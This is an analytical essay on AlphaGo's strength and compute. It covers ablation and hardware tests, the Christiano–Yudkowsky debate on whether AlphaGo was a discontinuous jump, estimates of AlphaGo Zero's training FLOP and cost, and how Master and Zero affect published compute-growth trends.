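Silver and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaGo contributed by switching off parts of the single-machine version and rating how well the rest played. When they removed the policy network, they used a simpler formula to suggest moves.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
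| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |

Without its policy and value networks, AlphaGo was 472 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone, probably because its rollouts contained less hand-written Go knowledge. The networks and the GPUs that ran them therefore account for its entire lead over earlier programs.

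The policy network added 959 points to the version with rollouts alone, while the value network added 620. Other groups had already trained weaker policy networks on human games, but a strong value network for full-sized Go was new. Adding it to a program that already had the policy network and rollouts raised its rating by 474 points, about half of single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

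The policy network was a strong player even without search. The version trained further by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%. Brundage writes that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs "even without MCTS" (Monte Carlo tree search), but the ratings do not support this. Without search, AlphaGo's own network trained on human games was rated 1,517, more than 400 points below Crazy Stone. The self-play version won 80% of its games against that network, which suggests a rating about 240 points higher, still below Crazy Stone's. Brundage may have meant the version without rollouts, which still uses search and, at 2,177, was stronger than every other program in the tournament.

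A more accurate network did not always make AlphaGo stronger. One test used a larger policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against the standard network when neither used search. With search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so it could make far fewer of them. As with Leela Chess Zero on old chess hardware, how much a network helps depends on how fast the computer can run it.

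### What the hardware added

Brundage thought that hardware had played a critical role. His evidence was DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different machines, at two seconds a move:

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional strength. Brundage took this as a sign that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He suggested that the same method might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman on the computers of ten or twenty years later, and probably could not have reached superhuman strength on those of ten or twenty years earlier.

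He also argued that AI has several separate records, including one for small teams with small computers and another for large teams with huge ones. The largest version of AlphaGo used far more computing power than any Go program reported before it, so comparing it with Crazy Stone mixes these two records. He thought AlphaGo had probably still improved on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less. He wrote that the version with one GPU was only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than Zen19X.

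His ratings and hardware figures agree with the AlphaGo paper, although the 280-GPU version was used only in these tests, not in the match with Fan Hui. His conclusion about equal hardware is harder to defend. The one-GPU version was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which implies an expected score of 81%, and AlphaGo had two seconds a move while Crazy Stone had five.

The one-GPU result also seems to be a special case. Adding a second GPU gained 557 points, more than half of the total gain in the table, while the next 278 GPUs added only 430. This is probably because 40 parallel searches were all waiting for the same chip to run both networks. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone and about 620 ahead of Zen19X.

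The comparison with darkforest supports the same conclusion. Darkforest's largest version used 64 GPUs, and the program's rank of 5 dan corresponds to about 1,700 on DeepMind's rating scale. If the largest version earned that rank, AlphaGo with two GPUs was about 1,000 points stronger, although it had six times as many CPUs.

Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen19X run on a cluster like AlphaGo's. The slope that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs, 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute, gives a rough estimate of the result. Moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to 1,202 would add about 390 points and bring it to about 2,320, still 820 short of AlphaGo Fan. This overstates the gain from the added CPUs because the slope includes software improvements, but it also leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Fan's lead over the two-GPU version of AlphaGo is similar to that estimated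 gain, at 402 points. On either estimate, extra hardware explains about a third of AlphaGo Fan's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone.

Brundage also used the hardware tests to look ahead to the Lee Sedol match. He extended the trend from two seconds a move to the equivalent of about five minutes, which gave AlphaGo a projected rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He expected algorithmic improvements on top of that.

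In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, both with five seconds a move, so longer thinking time cannot explain the 595-point difference. Faster chips may explain some of it, since AlphaGo Lee ran on TPUs instead of GPUs. DeepMind's power-consumption chart (2017) shows rated power falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, but TPUs do more arithmetic per watt, so AlphaGo Lee did not necessarily use less compute.

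### Forecasts from before the match

DeepMind staff and others said that experts had expected to wait another decade or more for a program as strong as AlphaGo. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind this claim. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had made a similar forecast in *Wired* in 2014. But Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

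Brundage put more trust in extrapolation. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. His predicted date of 2015 was only one year too early.

Yamashita's one accurate forecast is weak evidence, and it may have been right partly by luck. As Brundage acknowledges, progress slowed after 2011, and Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 was about 1,570 points below Lee's, which was around 3,500. At one stone, or 230 points, a year, programs would have needed almost seven years from 2015 to close that gap, catching up around 2022. By that estimate AlphaGo was six years early, and Coulom's forecast was a reasonable reading of the trend.

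### Christiano's estimate of the lead

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the size of AlphaGo's jump in an online conversation in September 2021. Christiano expects AI to progress fairly continuously. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, expects sudden jumps and considers AlphaGo an example.

Christiano started from a rate of improvement of one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, citing Grace, though her data end in 2013. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4–5 dan and AlphaGo Fan four to five stones higher about four years later. He attributed one of those stones to extra hardware. AlphaGo Fan was roughly on trend by these figures. Professional ranks are close together, so he thought AlphaGo Fan was only another one or two stones below the best humans, and that more compute could close the gap.

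He then conceded that this understated the jump, because AlphaGo Fan was a prototype that was still improving quickly. To measure progress "after the dust settles", he used the 2017 system, which he rated about eight stones above AlphaGo Fan. He calls this system AlphaZero, but the rating comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper. By that measure, DeepMind's program was seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He attributed about three of those stones to compute and estimated that the program was roughly six years ahead of schedule.

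DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Fan about five stones above Crazy Stone, but DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which was at 6 dan. Christiano puts the level for 2012 at 4–5 dan, which would be one or two stones weaker. AlphaGo Fan was therefore six to seven stones above the 2012 level after three years, or three to four stones ahead of a trend of one stone a year. Subtracting the one stone that Christiano allows for hardware leaves a lead of two to three stones, equal to two to three years of progress on that trend. Christiano's own figures gave no lead.

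After an objection from Yudkowsky, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points. He took the earlier rate as about 200 points a year, and the 2017 system as about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He attributed at least two of those years to better hardware during play. He also thought that self-play exaggerates rating differences at the top, and arrived at an estimate of seven to nine years. He later added that his best guess was probably ten, but didn't show how he reached it.

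The 3,200-point gap has the same dating problem. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, so the gap again seems to be measured from the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Counting from 2015 puts AlphaGo Zero 16.3 − 2, or about 14, years ahead before any corrections, and counting from a 4–5 dan program in 2012 puts it 12 to 14 years ahead. Christiano's figure of 11 years was therefore too low by his own method.

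### Was the metric chosen in hindsight?

Yudkowsky had objected to measuring progress in stones. He said that the obvious metric was Elo and that people who converted it to something else may have searched the past for a measure that made the jump look predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that the earlier programs had been 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as timed games.

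Christiano replied that by "a stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, not an actual handicap. He added that he had not made the graph of Go progress in hindsight, since it dated from 2014. The report he linked to is from 2013.

The reply about Elo is right, as his two estimates show. At 230 points a stone, 3,200 points are 13.9 stones. Subtracting five stones for expected progress and three for compute leaves 5.9, which at one stone a year is his original estimate of about six years. The Elo estimate was higher because he changed two other inputs. He used 200 points a year instead of 230, which adds 2.1 years, and allowed two years for hardware instead of three, which adds one more.

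Measuring strength in actual handicap stones would have made more difference, as Yudkowsky suspected. In DeepMind's tournament, a four-stone handicap was worth 458 Elo points to Pachi, 525 to Zen and 597 to Crazy Stone. In this small sample, the stronger the program, the more points each stone was worth. If that pattern holds for even stronger programs, a chart in handicap stones would show a smaller jump than one in Elo.

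The age of the graph protects the earlier rate of progress from hindsight, but little else. Christiano still had to choose which AlphaGo to measure, which older program to measure it from, and how much to subtract for hardware. The answer is much more sensitive to these choices, as the leads over the 2015 version of Crazy Stone show:

| System | Lead in points | Years ahead at 230 a year | At 200 a year | At 115 a year |
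| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo with one GPU | 252 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo with two GPUs | 809 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,211 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.3 |

The years for AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero account for the one and two years since 2015. The rate of 230 is Grace's one stone a year, and 200 is Christiano's figure. The rate of 115 assumes that programs improved from 4–5 dan to 6 dan between 2012 and 2015. It deserves the least weight because it covers only three years and relies on rounded ranks, but it shows how much a recent slowdown inflates the result. Starting from Zen19X instead of Crazy Stone would reduce each figure in the 200 column by about a year.

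AlphaGo Zero's figures are also the most exposed to self-play bias. AlphaGo Fan's rating is tied more closely to human play. It was 232 points above Fan Hui's, which implies an expected score of 79%, and AlphaGo Fan won eight of their ten games, including the informal ones. This agreement is not independent evidence that the rating is accurate, because DeepMind used those games to calculate it.

The best estimate of AlphaGo Fan's lead, as it appeared to observers, seems to be five to six years. After allowing for hardware, a fair guess is three and a half to four years, based on the row for two GPUs.

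### Adjusting for data and effort

Brundage also wanted to adjust for AlphaGo's training data. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, and he could not tell how good it would have been without them. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, but it required a lot of computation.

The other was effort. By his count, 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, more than on any Go program he knew of. They included David Silver and Aja Huang, who had substantial experience of computer Go. He thought the project was closer in scale to Deep Blue than to anything else in Go. He argued that we should expect progress when so many capable people work on a problem, and so be less impressed by the method. Christiano similarly said that fast progress was possible in Go because so few people had tried.

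Nobody has estimated the adjustment for effort, but it could be large. If DeepMind's arrival raised the total effort on computer Go fivefold and progress rose in proportion, the trend would be 1,000 points a year instead of 200, and AlphaGo Fan's lead would be little more than one year of progress. Progress probably rises less than proportionally, since a larger team duplicates some work and the easiest improvements come first, so this is close to the most that effort can explain.

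*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, discusses whether Go would still have seen a jump if there had been money in it earlier. Large teams might then have found the same improvements one at a time, over more years. This makes AlphaGo weaker evidence about fields that already attract heavy investment. The jump was still hard to foresee, because someone extrapolating Go ratings in 2014 would also have had to predict that a company with Google's resources was about to take up the game.

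## AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero: the largest training runs of their time

In January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo that DeepMind later named AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Training it took about 22 times as much compute as training any earlier system on record. AlphaGo Zero followed in October with roughly twice Master's training compute. By one widely used set of estimates, AlphaGo Zero's training run remained the largest until August 2021.

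AlphaGo Fan stood out for its strength, but Master and Zero also stand out on a chart of compute against date. According to Silver and colleagues, Master had the same network design, search and self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed input features of AlphaGo Lee. Their paper doesn't report Master's training time or number of games, so its compute is hard to estimate. For AlphaGo Zero, the paper gives nearly everything needed to count the compute directly.

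### Counting the operations

Training AlphaGo Zero consisted almost entirely of running its network, so the count starts with the cost of one run. A Go board has 361 points, and each layer of the network holds 256 numbers for every point. To calculate one number in the next layer, the network takes the 256 numbers at a point and at each of its eight neighbours, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. That is 9 × 256 = 2,304 multiply-and-add steps. The network does this for 256 numbers at each of the 361 points:

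2,304 × 256 × 361 ≈ 2.13 × 10^8 steps per layer

The version trained for 40 days has 79 of these layers, and each step is two operations:

2.13 × 10^8 × 79 × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per run

(The first layer is much smaller than the others because its input has only 17 numbers per point. Allowing for this gives 3.3 × 10^10.)

Over the 40 days, the program played 29 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. At about 200 moves a game, the total is:

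29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The number of moves per game is the least certain input, because the paper does not report it. The online estimate *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses 211. Using about 150, the typical length of a human game, would reduce the total to 2.4 × 10^23. Self-play games may be shorter than human games, because AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save computation. They may also be longer, because DeepMind switched resignation off in 10% of games, which could then last up to 722 moves.

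Some smaller corrections partly cancel out. Two lower the estimate: a simulation that reaches the end of a game does not need the network, and the search could reuse its evaluation of a position it had already reached by a different order of moves. Testing raises it, because DeepMind played 400 games between a new version of the network and the best version so far every 1,000 training steps. Over 3.1 million steps, that adds 1.24 million test games, about 4% of the number of self-play games. A total between 2 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP seems safe.

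The learning itself took very little of this. DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and learning from one position costs about as much as three runs of the network:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is 0.2% of the total.

OpenAI's estimate is half the count above. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which uses OpenAI's data, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference is within the margin of error OpenAI was aiming for, a factor of 2 to 3. Counting each multiply-and-add as one operation would produce almost exactly this gap, but OpenAI's published examples count it as two. OpenAI does not publish its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, so the cause is unclear.

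| What the figure covers | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Learning only, 40-day run | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| Self-play games, three-day run | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI's estimate | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Self-play games, 40-day run | 3.2 × 10^23 |

DeepMind used the name AlphaGo Zero for the programs from both the three-day run and the 40-day run, so the two are easy to confuse. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games with a network half as deep as the longer run's, so it used about a twelfth of the compute. Its program won the 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee. The compute charts show the 40-day run, which produced the program that beat Master. If DeepMind had stopped after three days, AlphaGo Zero would have used less compute than Master and only about four times as much as anything before Master.

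### Four chips for playing, thousands for training

In DeepMind's announcement, by contrast, Silver and Hassabis write that "it is the algorithmic change that makes the system much more powerful and efficient". Their chart shows power consumption falling between AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs, and AlphaGo Zero, which ran on 4 TPUs, but it covers only the power used for play, not training.

The paper does describe some of the training hardware, but only the part that did the learning: 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers. It leaves out the machines that played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates their number for the three-day run from the stated thinking time of 0.4 seconds a move:

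4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds / 3 days ≈ 1,595 machines

With four TPUs in each machine, that makes about 6,380 TPUs. By the same method, the 40-day run would have needed about 5,700 TPUs if its deeper network took 0.8 seconds a move, so DeepMind could have used much the same machines for both runs.

AlphaGo Zero could therefore be cheap to run and extremely expensive to train, because its method moves computation from play into training.

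DeepMind also had experimental evidence that the new design helped. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Silver and colleagues attribute the second gain partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to learning both tasks at once, which pushes the network towards features useful for both.

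But all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already used a great deal of compute to generate. The experiment therefore measures how much the design adds once those games exist, but not the contribution of the games.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training, by which time self-play had used roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Since the two networks had the same design, the advantage came from better training data, which DeepMind had used more compute to produce.

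DeepMind's claim about efficiency is well supported for play but untested for training, because the paper reports only that AlphaGo Lee trained for several months, not how much compute it used. Later reproductions that used less compute are better evidence of how much the method needed.

### OpenAI's trend and its critics

AlphaGo Zero is the end point of the trend OpenAI published in 2018, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. The two end points alone give this rate. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months.

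The largest training runs were already growing very fast before AlphaGo Zero, which continued the trend for another year. OpenAI estimated that Google's translation system of September 2016 used 79 petaflop/s-days, about 13,600 times AlexNet's figure. That implies a doubling every 3.5 months, although the estimate includes a guessed factor of about 30 for the larger production version. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 31 systems over nearly the same period, or 4.5 months without the large-scale systems.

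OpenAI attributes the growth in training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects typically used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns. When many chips train one network in the usual way, they have to combine their results after every step. Self-play avoids most of this problem because thousands of machines can play separate games and only occasionally need to fetch an updated network. OpenAI calls AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public example of this kind of parallelism. Go therefore suited very large training runs when most other problems did not.

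Carey asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He estimated that compute became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset a tenfold increase in use every year. The cost of the largest experiment would then grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $200 billion in five to six years. That was about 1% of US economic output, a share comparable to peak spending on the Manhattan Project. A private company with a limit of $20 billion would have to stop after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years at most. (Carey's calculation confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the five to six years to about 4.5 to 5.5, which hardly affects the argument.)

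OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the same data also support a more pessimistic interpretation. If recent progress required such an enormous increase in compute, then each further increase should achieve less than people had assumed. Progress should slow once budgets can no longer keep up.

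This argument works better for AlphaGo Zero than for AI research in general. OpenAI also lists important results that needed little compute, so the largest training run of a period is a poor guide to how much compute the period's progress required. For example, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017 and used 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train it. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much four months later.

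By 2021, the trend no longer held. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten between 2015 and 2018. The largest model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. That estimate seems low, because ten more doublings after AlphaGo Zero would have come to nearly 700 times GPT-3's compute.

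The trend did slow down, but the near-standstill appears only when the measurement starts from AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 44 times OpenAI's figure for Google's 2016 translation system, so compute doubled about every eight months between those two systems. How long AlphaGo Zero held the record depends on the estimate of its compute. GPT-3 overtook it in May 2020 if OpenAI's figure of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP is right, but under the count of 3.2 × 10^23 the two are practically level, and AlphaGo Zero could have held the record until 2021.

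### The Z-score rule

Sevilla and colleagues explained the conflicting results by separating large-scale systems from the rest. Written as a formula, their measure of how far a system lies from its contemporaries is the Z-score:

Z = (log C − average log C) / standard deviation of log C

Here C is the system's training compute. The limit for large-scale systems is the 0.76 mentioned earlier. The paper excludes systems with a Z-score below −2 from the analysis as low-compute outliers. Both limits were chosen by eye. The paper is inconsistent about which systems count as contemporaries, giving a window of 1.5 years either side in the text and two years in the table of definitions.

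Suppose that the window around AlphaGo Zero contained five other systems, with 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Their logarithms average 20, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The logarithm of 3.2 × 10^23 is 23.5, so for AlphaGo Zero:

Z = (23.5 − 20) / 1.41 ≈ 2.5

This is far above the limit. In this example, any system with more than about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP would count as large-scale, which is only 12 times the typical compute of 10^20. A system would be excluded for using too little compute only if it used almost 700 times less than the typical amount. Sevilla and colleagues chose this asymmetry to keep the systems that pushed compute upwards.

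The result also depends on which operations one counts. Counting only the learning would put AlphaGo Zero's compute at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and its Z-score at about 0.6, making it an ordinary system under the rule.

Very large systems can also keep other large ones from counting as large-scale. In the example, the system with 10^22 FLOP has a Z-score of 1.4 and qualifies. Adding Master and Zero to the window raises both the average and the standard deviation, so that system's score falls to 0.5 and it would no longer qualify. The effect is weaker in the real windows because they contain more systems.

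The estimated growth rate depends little on the exact limit. Lowering the limit from 0.76 to 0.54 increased the large-scale group from 20 systems to 32, but the group's doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues admit that several systems could reasonably be put in or left out of the group, including the poker program Libratus and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

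AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, is also in the large-scale group. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPU boards, each with a peak speed of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At 33% utilisation, this gives an estimated 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about the same amount, so the training compute of DeepMind's largest game projects stayed roughly the same over two years.

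Sevilla and colleagues offer several reasons why game systems, considered separately, show no consistent trend. There may be too few systems, or different games may need very different amounts of compute. They also point out that researchers have not advanced games as systematically as other fields, and that the data mix huge corporate projects with modest ones. All of these explanations are plausible. Developers also had little reason to pay for a larger Go training run once a program had beaten the best human players.

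### What the two systems do to the trend

An outlier's effect on a fitted trend line depends on where it falls in the date range. In 2018, Master and Zero were near the end of the available data, where unusually high points make the line steeper. Once later systems extended the data, the two fell in the first half of the large-scale period, where they make the line flatter.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated how quickly training compute doubled among systems that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022. The doubling time was 8.5 months with Master and Zero and 7.5 months without them, and the line fitted the data much better when they were left out. Excluding them also raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because it removes two systems but adds four later ones that had broken every record except those of Master and Zero.

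The paper's text describes a larger effect, with the trend including the two systems "noticeably slower, with a one-year doubling time", while the table gives 8.5 months. The table is probably right, because its fitted line rises from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in about six years, which is eight doublings of about nine months each. The one-year figure may come from an earlier version of the data. The table also has a mistake, since its interval for the trend without the two systems, 6.1 to 7.1 months, does not contain the estimate of 7.5.

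Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with about three times as many compute estimates. It also replaced the Z-score rule with a simpler definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest training runs when it came out. Outliers are less of a problem under this definition because Master and Zero fill only two of the ten places, however large they are, and don't raise the threshold for other models by increasing the standard deviation.

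| Measure | With Master and Zero | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sevilla and colleagues: doubling time of record-setters, 2016–2022 | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Variation explained by that line | 66% | 93% |
| Epoch AI: yearly growth of the top ten, 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Yearly growth of the top ten since about 2018 | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |

Including or excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero changes the estimated recent growth rate of compute, but not the long-term rate. Over five years, compute grows about 390-fold at a rate of 3.3 times a year, and about 1,300-fold at 4.2 times a year. These two systems from 2017 can therefore change a five-year forecast by a factor of more than three.

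Growth in training compute still slows somewhat when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded. Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, growth became harder because it required large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits AlphaGo Zero well. DeepMind had access to Google's TPUs and a training method that could use thousands of them, so it could reach about 30 times that level before others could follow.

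### A new trend, exceptional projects or a jump in spending

Sevilla and colleagues favour the view that a new trend of large-scale systems began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and ran alongside the older one. They argue that two trends predict developments after 2017 better than one, and that large companies had begun to spend far more than before, but they say they are not confident in the distinction. StellaAthena, a commenter on the forum version of their paper, called it "rather suspicious" and thought they had not defended it properly.

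The separation appears to have been temporary. In the paper's fitted trends, large-scale systems used over 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones in 2016, but only about 30 times as much by early 2022. Compute was doubling every six months for ordinary systems and about every eleven for large-scale ones. At those rates, the two groups would have merged within a few more years. This looks more like a sudden jump, after which ordinary systems began catching up, than two lasting trends.

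Master and Zero are outliers even within the large-scale group. The other record-setters lie close to a straight line, so the growth in large-scale training does not depend on these two systems. This supports treating them as special projects, although DeepMind also paid for a run of similar size to train AlphaStar.

People often cite a $35 million price for AlphaGo Zero as evidence of a jump in spending. Sevilla and colleagues list it alongside $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and warn that all three figures are rough. The $35 million figure is especially weak. In a footnote, Carey traces it to two separate sources that happen to give the same number.

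Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the company had trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware costing up to $35 million. This was the purchase price of machines that DeepMind also used for other projects. If the machines lasted three years, 40 days of use would account for less than 4% of that price, or about $1.3 million. The purchase price is also in doubt, because OpenAI thought that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing less than $10 million.

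*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses the public TPU price of $6.50 an hour to estimate that the three-day run cost about $3 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network that cost about twice as much to run, so it comes to about $35 million. Carey thinks Google's internal cost was probably a tenth of the public price, which would bring the 40-day run down to about $3 million. He estimates roughly $10 million for the whole project, including earlier experiments.

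The $35 million figure also seems too high compared with GPT-3, which used about as much compute for $4.6 million. At $35 million, AlphaGo Zero's compute would have cost around seven times as much per operation. On Carey's assumptions about falling prices, compute should have become only 1.6 to 4.5 times cheaper between the two training runs.

Spending rose sharply, whatever the exact price. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero used 24 times as much compute as Google's translation system had a year earlier. The price of compute cannot have fallen by more than about half in that time, so the training cost must have grown at least twelvefold. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that training costs across 124 systems grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022.

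The size of these runs probably reflects both a general jump in spending and features specific to these projects. Other companies had also started to pay for much larger training runs, which accounts for the rest of the large-scale group. DeepMind went further because it had a prestigious goal, Google's chips and a method that could use almost any number of machines to generate training data. This explanation doesn't require a separate law of growth for large systems.

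### How far the frontier has moved

Epoch AI now excludes Master and Zero when it estimates how fast frontier training compute has grown since 2018. The web page for the paper by Sevilla and colleagues refers readers to Epoch's newer analysis, in which Epoch recommends a single figure of 4- to 5-fold growth a year.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the direct count for AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, a training run by then would have used about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, over 50,000 times as much as Grok 4.

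The growth rate still depends on the starting point over this longer period. Training compute grew by an average of about 2.6-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. GPT-3 used almost the same compute as AlphaGo Zero but came out two and a half years later.

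## Later systems that matched earlier ones with less compute

DeepMind used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. If a later system reaches the same strength with much less compute, AlphaGo Zero may have needed some of its compute only because its method was immature. But later systems often have other advantages. Their makers may know from the start which design works, or may let the program search more during play. Researchers have reported 5-fold to 500-fold reductions in compute in Go, Dota 2 and Stratego, and some of these figures are much better supported than others.

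### The algorithmic efficiency gain

The algorithmic efficiency gain compares the training compute of two methods at equal strength:

algorithmic efficiency gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method

A gain of 8 means that, in hindsight, seven-eighths of the old compute was unnecessary. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated the gain for several tasks. Their main example is AlexNet, which went through its training images 90 times, at 0.77 billion operations an image by Hernandez and Brown's count. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy after going through the same images 4 times, at 0.39 billion operations an image:

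(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The measured efficiency gain depends on how long the older team trained its system. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Game-playing programs also tend to improve slowly late in training, so every successor looks more efficient if the first team keeps training through that stage.

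Like most compute estimates, the measure leaves out the experiments that led to the final run. It also leaves out the compute a method saved when it first made a result possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's Atari network, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. AlphaGo may therefore have been very efficient compared with earlier methods, even if it was wasteful compared with later ones.

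### AlphaZero in Go

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. It learns almost the same way as AlphaGo Zero, but runs 800 simulations per move during self-play instead of 1,600. It also skips the test games between each new network and the best earlier one.

Hernandez and Brown put the efficiency gain at 8. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

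4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

This calculation probably compares the wrong runs. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero fits the 40-day run, but *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) says that AlphaZero caught up with the three-day version, whose network was the same size as AlphaZero's. The three-day run used about a twelfth as much compute as the 40-day run. Dividing the gain of 8 by 12 gives about two-thirds, which would mean AlphaZero needed one and a half times as much compute as its predecessor to reach the same strength.

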